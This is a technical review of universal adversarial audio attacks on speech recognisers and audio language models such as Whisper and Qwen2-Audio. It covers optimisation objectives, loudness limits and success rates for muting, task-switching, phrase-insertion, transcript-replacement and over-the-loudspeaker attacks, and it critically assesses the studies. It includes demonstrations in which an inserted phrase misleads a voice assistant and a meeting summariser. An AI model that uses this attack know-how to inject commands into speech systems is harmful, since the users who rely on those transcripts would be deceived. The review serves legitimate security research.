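| Empty text | CTC model | 3.3% / 4.8% | +6.0 dB | 1.3% / 1.0% | −4.7 dB |
| "thank you" | LAS | 98.7% / 99.5% | −0.6 dB | 99.9% / 99.9% | −23.5 dB |
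| "thank you" | Transducer | 1.9% / 2.8% | +6.0 dB | 35.7% / 37.8% | −0.2 dB |
| "thank you" | CTC model | 0.0% / 0.0% | +6.0 dB | 0.0% / 0.1% | −0.3 dB |

These sounds are far louder than those in earlier attacks. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether a targeted universal sound exists, so they set $\epsilon$ to the full range of a 16-bit audio file and made no attempt to hide the sound. Even the additive sound that silenced LAS peaks at about 40% of the speech's own peak, and they report no test of whether people could still follow the speaker. The additive attacks on the transducer and the CTC model all reached the file format's ceiling, 6 dB above the speech or twice its amplitude, and still mostly failed.

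The success rate fell quickly when Lu and colleagues limited the sound's loudness. Without a limit, a prepended sound made the transducer return an empty transcript for 41.2% of the easier recordings. This fell to 28.6% when the sound's peak had to stay 12 dB below the speech, and to 3.3% at 18 dB below.

### Why does the decoder matter so much?

LAS ends its text by outputting an end symbol, and its attention mechanism selects which part of the audio to use for each token. Lu and colleagues plotted the attention for one attacked recording. It stayed on the opening frames while LAS wrote the target and then the end symbol, so LAS never used the remaining audio. The attacker therefore only has to control a few steps at the start, however long the recording is, and doesn't have to suppress the later speech.

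The transducer and the CTC model must process every frame, so they keep transcribing the clean speech that arrives after the four-second sound ends. Lu and colleagues checked this by sorting the transducer's results by recording length, with the empty text as the target. The additive attack's success dropped sharply once the recording was longer than the sound.

The prepended attack on the transducer worked about equally well at every length. Lu and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that the sound puts the decoder's recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, into a state from which it can't recover its alignment with the audio. This would help explain why prepending the sound works better than adding it to the speech. A prepended sound reaches the recogniser almost alone, so it can push the memory towards much the same state in every recording,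 whereas an added sound is mixed with a different voice each time.

A CTC model keeps no memory of the text it has written, and Lu and colleagues attribute its resistance to this. Their control experiment is consistent with that explanation. Adding four seconds of silence before each recording left the CTC model's word error rate at 3.6% on the easier test set, while the transducer's rose from 2.6% to 4.5% and LAS's from 4.9% to 11.9%. The recognisers whose error rates rose most were also the easiest to control with a prepended sound.

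But independence between frames can't be the whole explanation, because it only holds after the encoder has run. The encoder in these models combines information from across the recording, so a sound at the start could in principle change what the CTC model receives for later frames. Gradient descent didn't find such a sound in the experiments, but one may still exist.

Lu and colleagues also ran Neekhara and colleagues' untargeted attack on all three recognisers. The CTC model had the highest word error rates, 106.1% on the easier set and 121.2% on the harder one, against 87.5% and 100.6% for the transducer and 76.0% and 100.5% for LAS. It was still the hardest to steer towards a chosen text, so the success of an untargeted attack is weak evidence of whether a targeted one would work.

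Transcripts with those high error rates can also keep many of the speaker's words. In one untargeted example on LAS, it took 16 edits to turn the speaker's 13-word sentence into the transcript, an error rate of 123%. Six of the 13 words still appeared in order, including the last four, "anything else he said". Lu and colleagues chose to study targeted attacks partly for this reason.

### How long can the chosen text be?

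LAS with a prepended sound was the easiest case, so Lu and colleagues used it to try other texts.

| Target | Success, easier / harder test set | Loudness, easier set |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 99.5% / 99.4% | −30.9 dB |
| "hello" | 99.8% / 100.0% | −23.6 dB |
| "thank you" | 99.9% / 99.9% | −23.5 dB |
| "carpe diem" | 95.7% / 92.0% | −11.3 dB |
| "to be or not to be" | 66.9% / 71.8% | −18.1 dB |
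| The same line with "that is the question" added | 1.6% / 2.0% | not given |
| A 26-word sentence about Sisyphus | 0% / 0% | not given |

Rare words are harder to produce, since "carpe diem" is as short as "thank you" but needed a much louder sound and still failed more often. Length matters far more. The attack almost never produced the ten-word line from Hamlet, which requires about ten characters per second of sound. Carlini and Wagner's offline attack could put 50 characters per second into DeepSpeech's transcript. The recognisers differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a universal attacker can choose a short command and not a paragraph.

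### Steering a CTC model on short clips

Lu and colleagues concluded that targeted universal attacks exist for LAS and the transducer but not for CTC models. A 2021 attack by Zong and colleagues on DeepSpeech, a CTC model, contradicts this, at least for short recordings. According to *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the attack had two stages, one that ignored the added sound's loudness and one that reduced it. With five commands as targets, the success rate was about 99% after the first stage and averaged 54.21% after the second.

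Zong and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech 2, a successor to the recogniser in the earlier attacks, with target phrases such as "power off", "open the door" and "visit malicious dot com". They started with a single clip and added another whenever the sound produced the phrase on every clip in the set, until the set held 150 clips of two to four seconds each. The number of optimisation steps per new clip rose until there were about 20 clips, then fell because the sound was robust enough that another voice made little difference. This stage took 2.8 hours for "open the door" and 7.9 hours for "visit malicious dot com".

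To make the sound quieter, they lowered the cap on its peak by a fifth at a time, and stopped when they could no longer find a sound that worked on at least 80% of the 150 clips. Clipping alone gets in the way here, because a sample already at the cap stops responding to the gradient. They therefore added a penalty that grows with the amount by which each sample exceeds the cap $\tau$:

$$\sum_i \max\big(|\delta_i| - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

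The reduced sounds were still louder than Carlini and Wagner's, and Zong and colleagues judged the resulting audio poor in quality. They also tried hiding one of the sounds under piano music, quietly enough that a listener should not notice it. That version worked on 30.7% of unseen clips.

Success again meant an exact match with the target, so the successful 54% of transcripts contain none of the spoken words. The drop from at least 80% on the training clips to 54% on unseen ones is much larger than the gap of under three percentage points that Neekhara and colleagues found. Zong and colleagues used 150 training clips, compared with 5,000 for Neekhara and colleagues, and a targeted sound has less room for error.

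This attack used sounds of about four seconds on clips no longer than that, so no clean speech remained at the end. That can't fully explain why it worked on a CTC model when Google's attack didn't. Zong and colleagues took their 736 short clips from LibriSpeech's easier test set, the set of 2,620 recordings that Lu and colleagues used, and Google's additive sound produced "thank you" on none of those, short ones included. The training data is a likelier reason. Lu and colleagues optimised over recordings of every length. A four-second sound has little chance of working on the long ones, which probably contributed most of the loss and pulled the sound away from what would have worked on short ones. The two CTC models also differ in design. Training Google's sound on short clips alone would help to separate these explanations.

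Zong and colleagues also ran their sounds through DeepSpeech 2 without any speech, and the recogniser wrote the target phrase. For the three phrases they show, the first 60% of the sound was enough to produce the complete text, so the rest seems only to keep the recogniser from writing more. They think of the sound as the signal and the speech as noise that the sound has been trained to withstand, much as Zhang and colleagues concluded for images. Lu and colleagues similarly noticed that their sounds contain noises resembling the target phrase.

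If so, a targeted universal sound may be partly a distorted recording of the command. This matters when the sound is loud. Google's additive "thank you" for LAS peaks at 94% of the speech's peak, and a person saying "thank you" over the speaker at that volume might also change the transcript. Lu and colleagues compare their sounds with silence and with earlier attacks, but not with a plain recording of the phrase at the same level, so it is hard to judge how much the optimisation contributes. Sun and colleagues use two sounds, one that makes the recogniser label speech as noise and another that makes it transcribe the command. They report an average success rate of 64.6% over ten commands.

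### Copying the encoder's response to a command

Attacking a recogniser end to end takes a lot of computation when its decoder is a large language model, because each step needs gradients through billions of parameters. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* describes an attack that avoids this. The target was Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an open model that feeds the output of Whisper's encoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model. The attacker needs gradients only through the encoder, which is public.

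The method starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command. The attacker runs this recording through the encoder once and stores the result, a sequence of $L$ vectors $B_1, \dots, B_L$. For each training recording, the attacker then adds the current sound, obtains the encoder's output $A_1, \dots, A_L$, and measures how far the two sequences point in different directions:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(1 - \cos\theta_t\big)$$

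Here $\theta_t$ is the angle between $A_t$ and $B_t$. The term in brackets is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle widens. The optimiser adjusts the sound to reduce the average of this term. The language model receives the audio only through these vectors, so if they match closely enough, it should write what it would have written if the speaker had given the command. The loss covers all $L$ positions, including those after the command ends, so it should also train the sound to suppress the leftover speech.

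The researchers made one sound for each of three commands, using LibriSpeech recordings and 30,000 optimisation steps. On a workstation graphics card, 1,000 steps took about two minutes, compared with seven and a half minutes when they went through the whole model. At the faster speed, 30,000 steps would take about an hour, about the time Carlini and Wagner needed for a single recording on an older card.

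They then tested each sound on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections not used in training. MInDS-14 contains telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian accents, and Speech Commands contains one-second clips of single keywords.

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | Random noise, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MInDS-14 | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
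| LibriSpeech, harder test set | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech Commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Average of the three | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |

An attack counted as successful only if the entire transcript matched the command, apart from punctuation, capitalisation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", the researchers also accepted spellings such as "quinn" and "quin". A transcript that contained the command plus some of the speaker's words counted as a failure, so in a successful attack the command replaced everything the speaker said, as in the 2021 attacks.

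The zeros for random noise show only that the model doesn't write these phrases by chance, as anyone would expect. A more informative control would be the synthetic voice itself, played as quietly as the optimised sound.

"Hey Qwen" is the shortest command and the least successful. The paper attributes this to the one-second clips and the sounds they happen to contain. Yet "I will delete your data" did better on those clips than on any others, so short clips can't be the main problem. The rarity of the word "Qwen" is a simpler explanation, since Lu and colleagues also found "carpe diem" harder to produce than "thank you".

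The sound's peak could not exceed 0.02, where 1 is the loudest value the audio can hold. Lu and colleagues' measurements imply that recordings in LibriSpeech's harder test set typically peak at a little under half of that maximum. The sound is therefore about −27 dB relative to the speech, slightly louder than the loudest one Neekhara and colleagues tried. The rough conversion used earlier gives a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 13 dB. The paper calls the sound imperceptible, but supports this with spectrograms (pictures of the energy at each frequency over time) rather than a listening test. The sound is still far quieter than Google's additive sounds, though Lu and colleagues weren't trying to find the quietest sound that would work.

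The paper presents the three commands as tests of unauthorised activation, command injection and hijacked behaviour, but the experiment measured only transcription. A model that transcribes "unlock the door" hasn't necessarily treated the words as a request, and the experiment didn't include an assistant that could act on them.

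## How can a short sound played before the speech mute or steer a recogniser?

Most of the targeted sounds described so far played over the speaker's voice and had to override it. With LAS, an encoder-decoder model, Lu and colleagues could use a far quieter sound by playing it before the speech. Since 2024, several groups have built much shorter prepended sounds that stop Whisper from transcribing, switch it to a different task, add a phrase before the speaker's words in the transcript, or replace those words.

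### Why the opening audio matters

Since Whisper is an encoder-decoder model, the probability that it gives to a whole text $y$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x, T) = \prod_{m} P(y_m \mid y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}, x, T)$$

Here $x$ is the audio and $T$ is the task. Before the decoder writes anything, the program running Whisper gives it a few special tokens that don't correspond to any word. They mark the start of the transcript, specify the language, and set the task, which is either to transcribe the speech or to translate it into English. The decoder then adds tokens until it produces another special token, end-of-text, at which point the program stops decoding and returns the text.

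An attacker who can only play sounds can't change $T$, but the attacker's sound is at the start of $x$, which the decoder uses to produce the first words of the transcript. Liu and colleagues argue that the sound therefore has an outsized influence on the first few tokens, which in turn influence the later ones. A decoder that has begun with the wrong phrase is likely to continue as if that phrase were correct.

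Whisper's end-of-text token ends the transcript, as the end symbol does in LAS. An attacker can therefore silence Whisper by making it wrongly predict this one token first.

### Silencing Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, set out to make end-of-text the very first token. They looked for a sound $\tilde{x}$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end-of-text} \mid \tilde{x} \oplus x^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{x}\|_\infty \le 0.02$$

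where $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(J)}$ are the training recordings and $\oplus$ joins two sounds end to end. The objective multiplies the probabilities, so one recording on which the sound fails badly drags the whole product down, and the optimiser can't settle for doing well on the easy ones. End-of-text has no pronunciation, and nobody could record a person saying it. The optimiser can still find a sound that has the same effect on the network as a spoken word would have.

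Raina and colleagues made a separate 0.64-second sound for each of eight versions of Whisper, ranging from 39 million to 769 million parameters, and tested them on the 2,939 recordings in LibriSpeech's harder test set. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty. Without the attack, none were empty, and the average transcript had about 18 words. A random sound of the same kind had no effect.

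Lu and colleagues had already silenced LAS in 2021, so "Muting Whisper" isn't quite right to describe muting as a new objective. But its sound is only about a sixth as long as theirs, and it works on Whisper, a widely used recogniser.

Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio, using the gradient of that token's probability. On Whisper's multilingual medium model, the gradient's average size was 3,371 for the attacker's sound and 143 for the speech when the attack succeeded, and 314 and 803 when it failed. This fits the idea that the sound controls the decoder's first step. They also ruled out Whisper's no-speech detector as the cause of the muting, because it never classified an attacked recording as containing no speech.

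The few recordings that the sound failed to mute were mostly long. On the smallest multilingual model, they would normally produce 75 words each, four times the average. With the sound added, their transcripts averaged 11 words. Whisper handles audio in 30-second stretches, which may explain part of this, because a sound at the start of a recording isn't in the second stretch. At the test set's average pace of just under three words a second, 75 words take about 26 seconds, so some of these recordings probably ran past 30 seconds. That can't be the whole explanation, since the failures on the multilingual medium model averaged 43 words, or about 15 seconds. All the test collections consist of short clips, so it's unclear what one sound at the start would do to an hour-long meeting.

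Sounds trained on audiobooks also muted Whisper on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short sentences that volunteers had read aloud, with success between 92.4% and 100%. They carried over much less well to translation. The researchers played the same sounds before French, German, Russian and Korean speech, with Whisper set to translate into English:

| Whisper model (multilingual) | French | German | Russian | Korean |
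|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Larger models clearly resist the attack better. Raina and colleagues also think the sound works less well the further a language is from English, but the table hardly supports this. The medium model resisted best on French, and the small model worst on Korean. The experiment also changed the task and the spoken language together, so we can't tell which of the two weakened the attack.

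The 0.02 cap, roughly 27 dB below the peak of the speech, is the same one that the encoder-only attack on Qwen2-Audio used. At that level, a prepended sound is easier to hear than an additive one because it plays in the quiet before the speech, where no voice masks it. Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is brief and looks weak beside speech on a spectrogram, but they also expect it to sound like static, and they report no listening test.

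### How much quieter can the muting sound get?

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) tested how much of that loudness and length the attack needs, using recordings of TED talks and the English-only models tiny and small. At the same length of 0.64 seconds, but with the loudness cap lowered from 0.02 to 0.005 (12 dB), the sound still silenced tiny on every test recording and small on 97.9% of them. At a cap of 0.0025, the figures fell to 74.2% and 9.4%. A 0.4-second sound at the 0.005 cap silenced tiny on 80.4% of recordings and small on 94.8%.

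To go further they relaxed the goal. Instead of demanding end-of-text as the first token, they rewarded the sound for making it likely at any of the first few positions:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{t=1}^{n_j} \log P\big(y_t = \text{end-of-text} \mid \tilde{x} \oplus x^{(j)},\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $n_j$ is a fixed small number of tokens, or the length of the transcript if that is shorter. This objective allows Whisper to write a few words, as long as it stops soon afterwards. Wong and Shen call this partial suppression, as opposed to complete suppression. The table compares the two by the share of transcripts that were empty.

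| Sound | tiny: complete | tiny: partial | small: complete | small: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s, cap 0.005 | 100% | 96.4% | 97.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.64 s, cap 0.0025 | 74.2% | 43.2% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 0.64 s, cap 0.00125 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 s, cap 0.005 | 80.4% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 0% |
| 0.3 s, cap 0.005 | 37.6% | 87.6% | 69.1% | 0% |

Partial suppression helps with short sounds on the tiny model. On the small model it barely silences anything, which Wong and Shen attribute to the optimisation not converging because they ran out of computing resources. They still conclude that there is promising evidence that partial suppression is the better attack, but that evidence comes from only one model.

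The attack doesn't need to produce empty transcripts, so word error rates are also reported. On the tiny model, the partial sound with a cap of 0.00125 (24 dB below the original) gave an error rate of 97%, against 37.5% with a random sound. However, the attacked transcripts kept about nine tenths of their usual length, and their BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences match the correct text, only fell from 0.65 to 0.56. It is hard to see how a text could get nearly every word wrong and still match that well. Until someone repeats the measurement, the safer finding is the earlier one, that on these two models the original muting sound was about 12 dB louder than it had to be.

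The position of the sound matters too. When the sound came half a second into the recording, complete suppression worked on 8.2% of recordings for the small model and 0.5% for the tiny model. The success rate varies erratically with position, and for the tiny model it was back up to 91.2% at 1.5 seconds. Wong and Shen ran most experiments once, on 250 test recordings, and warn that they can't tell outliers from trends.

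### Switching the task

A prepended sound can also change a recogniser's task instead of muting it. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used one to make Whisper translate when its settings called for transcription, so a French speaker who expects a French transcript gets an English translation.

To find the sound, they first ran Whisper in translation mode on each clean training recording $x_j$ and kept the English text, $y_j^{\text{tl}}$. Then they put Whisper back into transcription mode and looked for the sound that made those translations most probable:

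$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \prod_{j} P\big(y_j^{\text{tl}} \mid \tilde{x} \oplus x_j,\; T = \text{transcribe}\big)$$

The attacker chooses the task, but the words still come from the speaker, and the task must be one the model can already perform. Raina and Gales attacked only Whisper's medium model because the smaller versions translate too poorly for the attack to be meaningful.

They tried three sounds of increasing strength on French speech. In the table, "English output" is the average probability, according to a language detector, that the text is English. The last two columns compare the text with a reference English translation. BLEU here runs from 0 to 100.

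| Whisper's mode and the sound | English output | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, no sound | 0% | 115% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe, 0.64 s, cap 0.02 | 42.9% | 91.5% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe, 0.64 s, cap 0.2 | 62.4% | 79.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe, 5.12 s, cap 2.0 | 98.2% | 57.6% | 17.5 |
| Translate, no sound | 100% | 55.3% | 17.4 |

The strongest sound makes Whisper translate almost as well as it does in its real translation mode, but it is also the least practical. Its amplitude cap of 2.0 has no effect, because an audio file on the usual scale can't hold a value above 1, so the sound can be as loud as the file allows. A quiet 0.64-second sound, the size that muted Whisper on nearly every recording, switches it to translation less than half the time.

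Whisper's output was either fully English or fully French for nearly every recording, so the figure of 42.9% doesn't reflect a mix of the two languages within transcripts. A stronger sound moved more recordings from French to English. Raina and Gales report this split without explaining it, but the product formula suggests a reason. Once the decoder has written a few English words, the most probable continuation is more English, and the same goes for French, so the sound probably has to steer only the first few tokens.

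With the strongest setting, sounds for German, Russian and Korean speech also gave English output more than 95% of the time, but the translations were worse. For Russian, the BLEU score was 10.4, compared with 14.6 in normal translation mode, and much of the drop came from extra words. With the attack, 167 of the Russian translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without it. The optimiser seems to have found a sound that Whisper mistakes for those words, perhaps because starting a sentence in English makes Whisper likely to continue in English.

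*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025), from the same Cambridge group, extends both the muting and the task attack to Qwen2-Audio and to Granite-Speech, another model with a language-model decoder. The attacks needed longer sounds on these models than on Whisper. The paper also makes the muting selective, so that a sound silences the model only for speakers of one gender or one language.

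### Putting a phrase in front of the transcript

Neither silence nor a change of task lets the attacker choose any words. Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack does, and their least conspicuous version keeps the speaker's words as well. The aim is a transcript that opens with the attacker's phrase and continues with a faithful record of the speech. If $f(x)$ is the recogniser's normal transcript of a recording and $y_p$ is the phrase, the optimiser trains the sound $\hat{x}$ to produce the phrase followed by the normal transcript:

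$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\hat{x} \oplus x),\; y_p \,\|\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $\|$ joins two texts, $\mathcal{L}$ is the recogniser's usual training loss, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the training speech. Because the target includes $f(x)$, the loss penalises any damage to the rest of the transcript, which it would not do if the target were the phrase alone.

Liu and colleagues tested attacks on 13 open models from four families, aiming to insert a phrase, replace the transcript or degrade it. The phrase to insert was "Give me a wrong answer", and an insertion attack succeeded if the transcript began with it. The third column gives the errors in the rest of the transcript, compared with the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording.

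| Family | Insertion: success | Insertion: errors in the rest | Replacement: success | Degradation: word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (3 CTC models) | 94.2–99.9% | 1.1–4.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Omnilingual, CTC version (2 models) | 99.6–99.8% | 2.2–3.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Omnilingual, language-model decoder (2 models) | 99.9–100% | 2.0–2.1% | 91.5–91.8% | 151–181% |
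| Whisper (6 encoder-decoder models) | 92.1–99.7% | 10.3–20.8% | 83.9–99.6% | 99.7–103.4% |

Insertion succeeded on 97.6% of recordings on average. The five CTC models averaged 98.0% and the eight others 97.3%, and the CTC models made far fewer mistakes in the speech that followed. For insertion, these results count against the claim Liu and colleagues use to motivate the attack, that encoder-decoder models are "uniquely susceptible" to a prepended sound.

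In a CTC model, the attacker's sound covers only its own frames, so it can produce the phrase there while the model transcribes the later frames almost as usual. Whisper's decoder has to write a phrase that no one spoke and then resume at the right place in the real speech, and it sometimes loses words. On the newest and largest versions of Whisper, about a fifth of the words after the phrase differed from the normal transcript, which an attentive reader might notice.

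The sounds lasted between 1 and 1.5 seconds. When Liu and colleagues shortened them to a quarter of a second, insertion almost never worked on any of the four models they tried. For the two CTC models, this is because a quarter of a second is about 12 frames, too few for the phrase's 22 characters. At half a second, or about 25 frames, one Wav2Vec 2.0 model wrote the phrase 89.6% of the time and another only 7.6%.

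### Replacing or ruining the whole transcript

To replace the transcript, the attacker drops $f(x)$ from the target and keeps only the chosen text. As in the muting attack, the decoder has to write end-of-text before it reaches the speaker's words, but here it writes the whole command first. Liu and colleagues used "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and counted only exact matches as successes. They report an average success rate of 93.4%, although the eight results in their table average 94.4%. The replacement sounds lasted between 1.75 and 3 seconds, longer than the insertion ones, and Liu and colleagues allowed them to be louder.

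None of the eight models is a CTC model. Liu and colleagues present one design that serves all three aims on both CTC and encoder-decoder models, but they demonstrate it on both kinds of model only for insertion. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Lu and colleagues, who failed to replace a CTC model's transcript with a prepended sound.

The third aim is to make the transcript useless, without aiming for any particular wrong text. One way is to train the sound to make the normal transcript improbable, as Neekhara and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues found that this had little effect on the larger versions of Whisper, with word error rates of 16.4% on large-v3 and 7.5% on its faster variant, turbo. They instead trained the sound to push the encoder's output, $h$, as far as possible from its normal value, maximising the mean squared difference between $h(\hat{x} \oplus x)$ and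 $h(x)$. The decoder depends on that output at every step, and the error rates rose to 103.4% and 101.3%. On the smaller base and medium models, the older objective already gave error rates close to 100%, so the change made little difference.

All six versions of Whisper had error rates within four points of 100%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so it's likely that these sounds mostly silence Whisper instead of making it write nonsense. Liu and colleagues don't report deletions separately from other errors, so their results can't confirm this. The two Omnilingual models, at 151% and 181%, must be writing a lot of extra text.

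### Through a loudspeaker

In the experiments described so far, a program joined the sound to a clean recording. Liu and colleagues also played their sounds through a portable loudspeaker while a laptop recorded. They trained the sounds to work despite the distortions of a room, and disguised them by starting from a phone notification tone or a car horn and keeping the result close to it. Insertion worked 91.5% of the time and replacement 89.5%, averaged over an office, a flat with a noisy air conditioner, and a car that was parked, idling or cruising.

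| Setting | Insertion: success | Replacement: success |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 91–95% | 90–96.7% |
| Flat | 84–92% | 85–91.7% |
| Car, engine off | 97–100% | 96.7% |
| Car, idling | 96.7–100% | 93.3% |
| Car, cruising | 76.7–83.3% | 73.3% |

Each range covers the three models tested: two versions of Whisper and one Omnilingual model with a language-model decoder. The tests included no CTC models. Replacement has results for only seven of the twelve combinations of setting and model, with no reason given for the gaps.

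Indoors, the loudspeaker stood only 20 cm from the victim's laptop for insertion and 10 cm for replacement, in practice on the same desk. In the car, it sat near the driver's seat with the laptop on the passenger seat.

The speech was also far less varied than the number of trials suggests. Indoors, the researchers played two recordings ten times each with each sound, and in the car they used only one recording. In the insertion tests on the turbo version of Whisper, errors in the rest of the transcript fell from 20.8% in the digital test to between 1.1% and 1.3% through the loudspeaker. Playing the sound through the air would not reduce these errors. The phrases and the training also differed, but the most likely reason for the drop is that two recordings can't represent a test set of thousands.

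Another test used live speech from five people with English, American and Chinese accents, who talked freely while the attacker's sound played at the start of their speech or during a pause. This test is the closest to a real attack in this line of work. Liu and colleagues attacked only Whisper's base model, and they show the success rates in a chart and describe them as consistently high. This test and the others used only English speech and white-box attacks.

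Liu and colleagues tested the disguise by asking 20 listeners to rate clips from 1 to 5. Genuine environmental sounds scored 4.1 for naturalness, and the attack sounds scored 2.4 to 2.9, depending on the target model. For unusualness, where 3 means "moderately unusual", genuine sounds scored 1.7 and the attack sounds 2.8 to 3.4. Listeners had been told that the clips were ordinary recordings of everyday sounds, so a suspicious listener might well have judged them less natural. Liu and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio of 12.6 to 25.1 dB between the attack sounds and their templates. This ratio measures how closely an attack sound matches its template, such as a car horn, not how loud it is relative to the person speaking.

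Two demonstrations showed how inserted text can affect software that uses the transcript. An open-source voice assistant passed Whisper's transcript to a language model. When someone asked for the capital of the United States just after the attacker's sound, the transcript began with "Give me a wrong answer", and the assistant answered Albuquerque. In an open-source note-taking program, a sound played near the end of a recorded meeting inserted "Next week's meeting is cancelled", and the written summary included the cancellation. These single cases show that an inserted phrase can mislead such software, but not how often it would.

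During the first demonstration, Zoom transcribed the same conversation and wrote down only the real question, so the sound, built for Whisper, had no visible effect on a different recogniser in the same room. Liu and colleagues also take this as confirmation that a person wouldn't notice the hidden phrase. But a person might easily notice a strange noise without hearing any words in it, and a recogniser's transcript can't be used to check that.

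## Does a precomputed sound need to be timed to the speech, and does it survive a room?

A sound played just before the speech doesn't have to line up with any word, and Liu and colleagues' sounds worked about nine times in ten through a loudspeaker. A sound played over the speech is harder to deliver, even when it is computed in advance, because the attacker has to start it during someone else's sentence, and the loudspeaker, room and microphone distort it before it reaches the recogniser.

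### What reaches the recogniser

In a digital test, a program adds the sound to the recording sample by sample. In a room, walls and furniture also reflect the sound, and each reflection takes a longer path to the microphone. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds late, which is half the step between two DeepSpeech frames. Each frame then contains sound the attacker meant for earlier frames as well as the sound meant for that one. Loudspeakers and microphones also pass some frequencies more strongly than others, and fans, traffic and other voices add noise.

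The echoes have a convenient mathematical description. If the loudspeaker emits a single click, the microphone records the click followed by a trail of fainter copies. This recording is called the room impulse response, $h$. Each sample of the attacker's sound $\delta$ behaves like a small click with its own trail, so the room turns $\delta$ into

$$(h * \delta)[t] = \sum_k h[k]\,\delta[t-k]$$

The attacker can compute gradients through this sum as easily as through the recogniser. But $h$ depends on the room and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, which the attacker usually doesn't know in advance.

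### Training on many rooms and many moments

The standard remedy is to train the sound on a large number of possible conditions, so that it can't rely on any one of them. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse* (2020), applied this to unknown timing, rooms and noise together. Leaving out a filter that confines the sound to frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones can handle, the training audio is

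$$T(\delta, x) = x + h * \text{shift}(\delta, \tau) + w$$

where $x$ is a recording of speech, $\text{shift}(\delta,\tau)$ is the sound delayed by a random time $\tau$, and $w$ is a random stretch of background noise. The attacker then minimises the average loss for the chosen output $y'$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau,\,h,\,w}\Big[\ell\big(T(\delta,x),\, y'\big)\Big] + \alpha\,\|\delta\|_2$$

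The second term keeps the sound quiet. The average can't be computed exactly, so at each step the optimiser picks a random delay, room response and noise recording, and adjusts the sound for that combination. Over thousands of steps, adjustments that help in only one room or at one delay tend to cancel out. Li, Wu and colleagues used 218 responses measured in real rooms and 92 noise recordings, and varied the delay in steps of a single audio sample. They borrowed this method, called expectation over transformation, from image research.

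The resulting sound lacks the fine detail that would make it strongest under one set of conditions, so it has to be louder or more conspicuous to work as often, as Carlini and Wagner's noise-resistant perturbations had to be. Li, Wu and colleagues disguised their sounds as bird song, but training them to work in rooms made the disguise worse. For the sounds that attacked a command classifier, the signal-to-noise ratio between the disguise and the optimiser's changes fell from 13.7 dB without room training to 6.0 dB with it.

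### Half a second of sound against ten commands

AdvPulse attacks two systems. One identifies which of ten enrolled speakers is talking in a 1.75-second clip, and the other identifies which of ten words, such as "yes", "stop" and "go", a one-second clip contains. Neither transcribes full sentences. Each attack sound lasts half a second and is designed to produce one particular wrong answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues first mixed the attack sounds into recordings digitally, at every delay in steps of a millisecond. They then played the sounds through loudspeakers while another loudspeaker played the victim's speech. Indoors, they played the attack sounds 1.6 to 3 metres from the microphone, at 50 to 55 decibels against about 60 for the speech.

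| Setting | Speaker recognition: success | Ten commands: success |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, average over all delays | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Office, two layouts | 82.7% and 92.4% | 91.1% and 92.0% |
| Flat | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| Car, engine off | 96% | 100% |
| Car, idling | 96% | 98% |
| Car, cruising | 74% | 78% |

Four people spoke commands live into a phone while a nearby laptop or a loudspeaker a metre away played the attack, which failed in 3 of 240 trials. When one participant spoke at about 60 decibels, a 50-decibel attack succeeded in 47 of 50 trials, and a 45-decibel attack, barely louder than the noise of the room, succeeded in 32 of 50. The success rate fell gradually with distance, from 100% at 1.5 metres to 62% at 5 metres.

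These results make a good case that timing needn't matter for a classifier, but "universal" has a narrow meaning here. Li, Wu and colleagues made a separate sound for each pair of true and false answers, 90 for each system, and trained each one only on recordings of the true answer. A sound that turns "stop" into "on" is meant to work on anyone's "stop" at any delay, but they report no test of it on "left" or "go". An attacker has to know which command is coming in order to choose the right sound.

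### Why ten commands are not a vocabulary

A classifier combines evidence from the whole clip into one decision, so strong false evidence in any half-second can outweigh the rest, and its timing hardly matters. In a preliminary test, Li, Wu and colleagues used a sound of only 0.16 seconds to change which speaker the system identified, and it worked even when they placed it in a pause in the speech.

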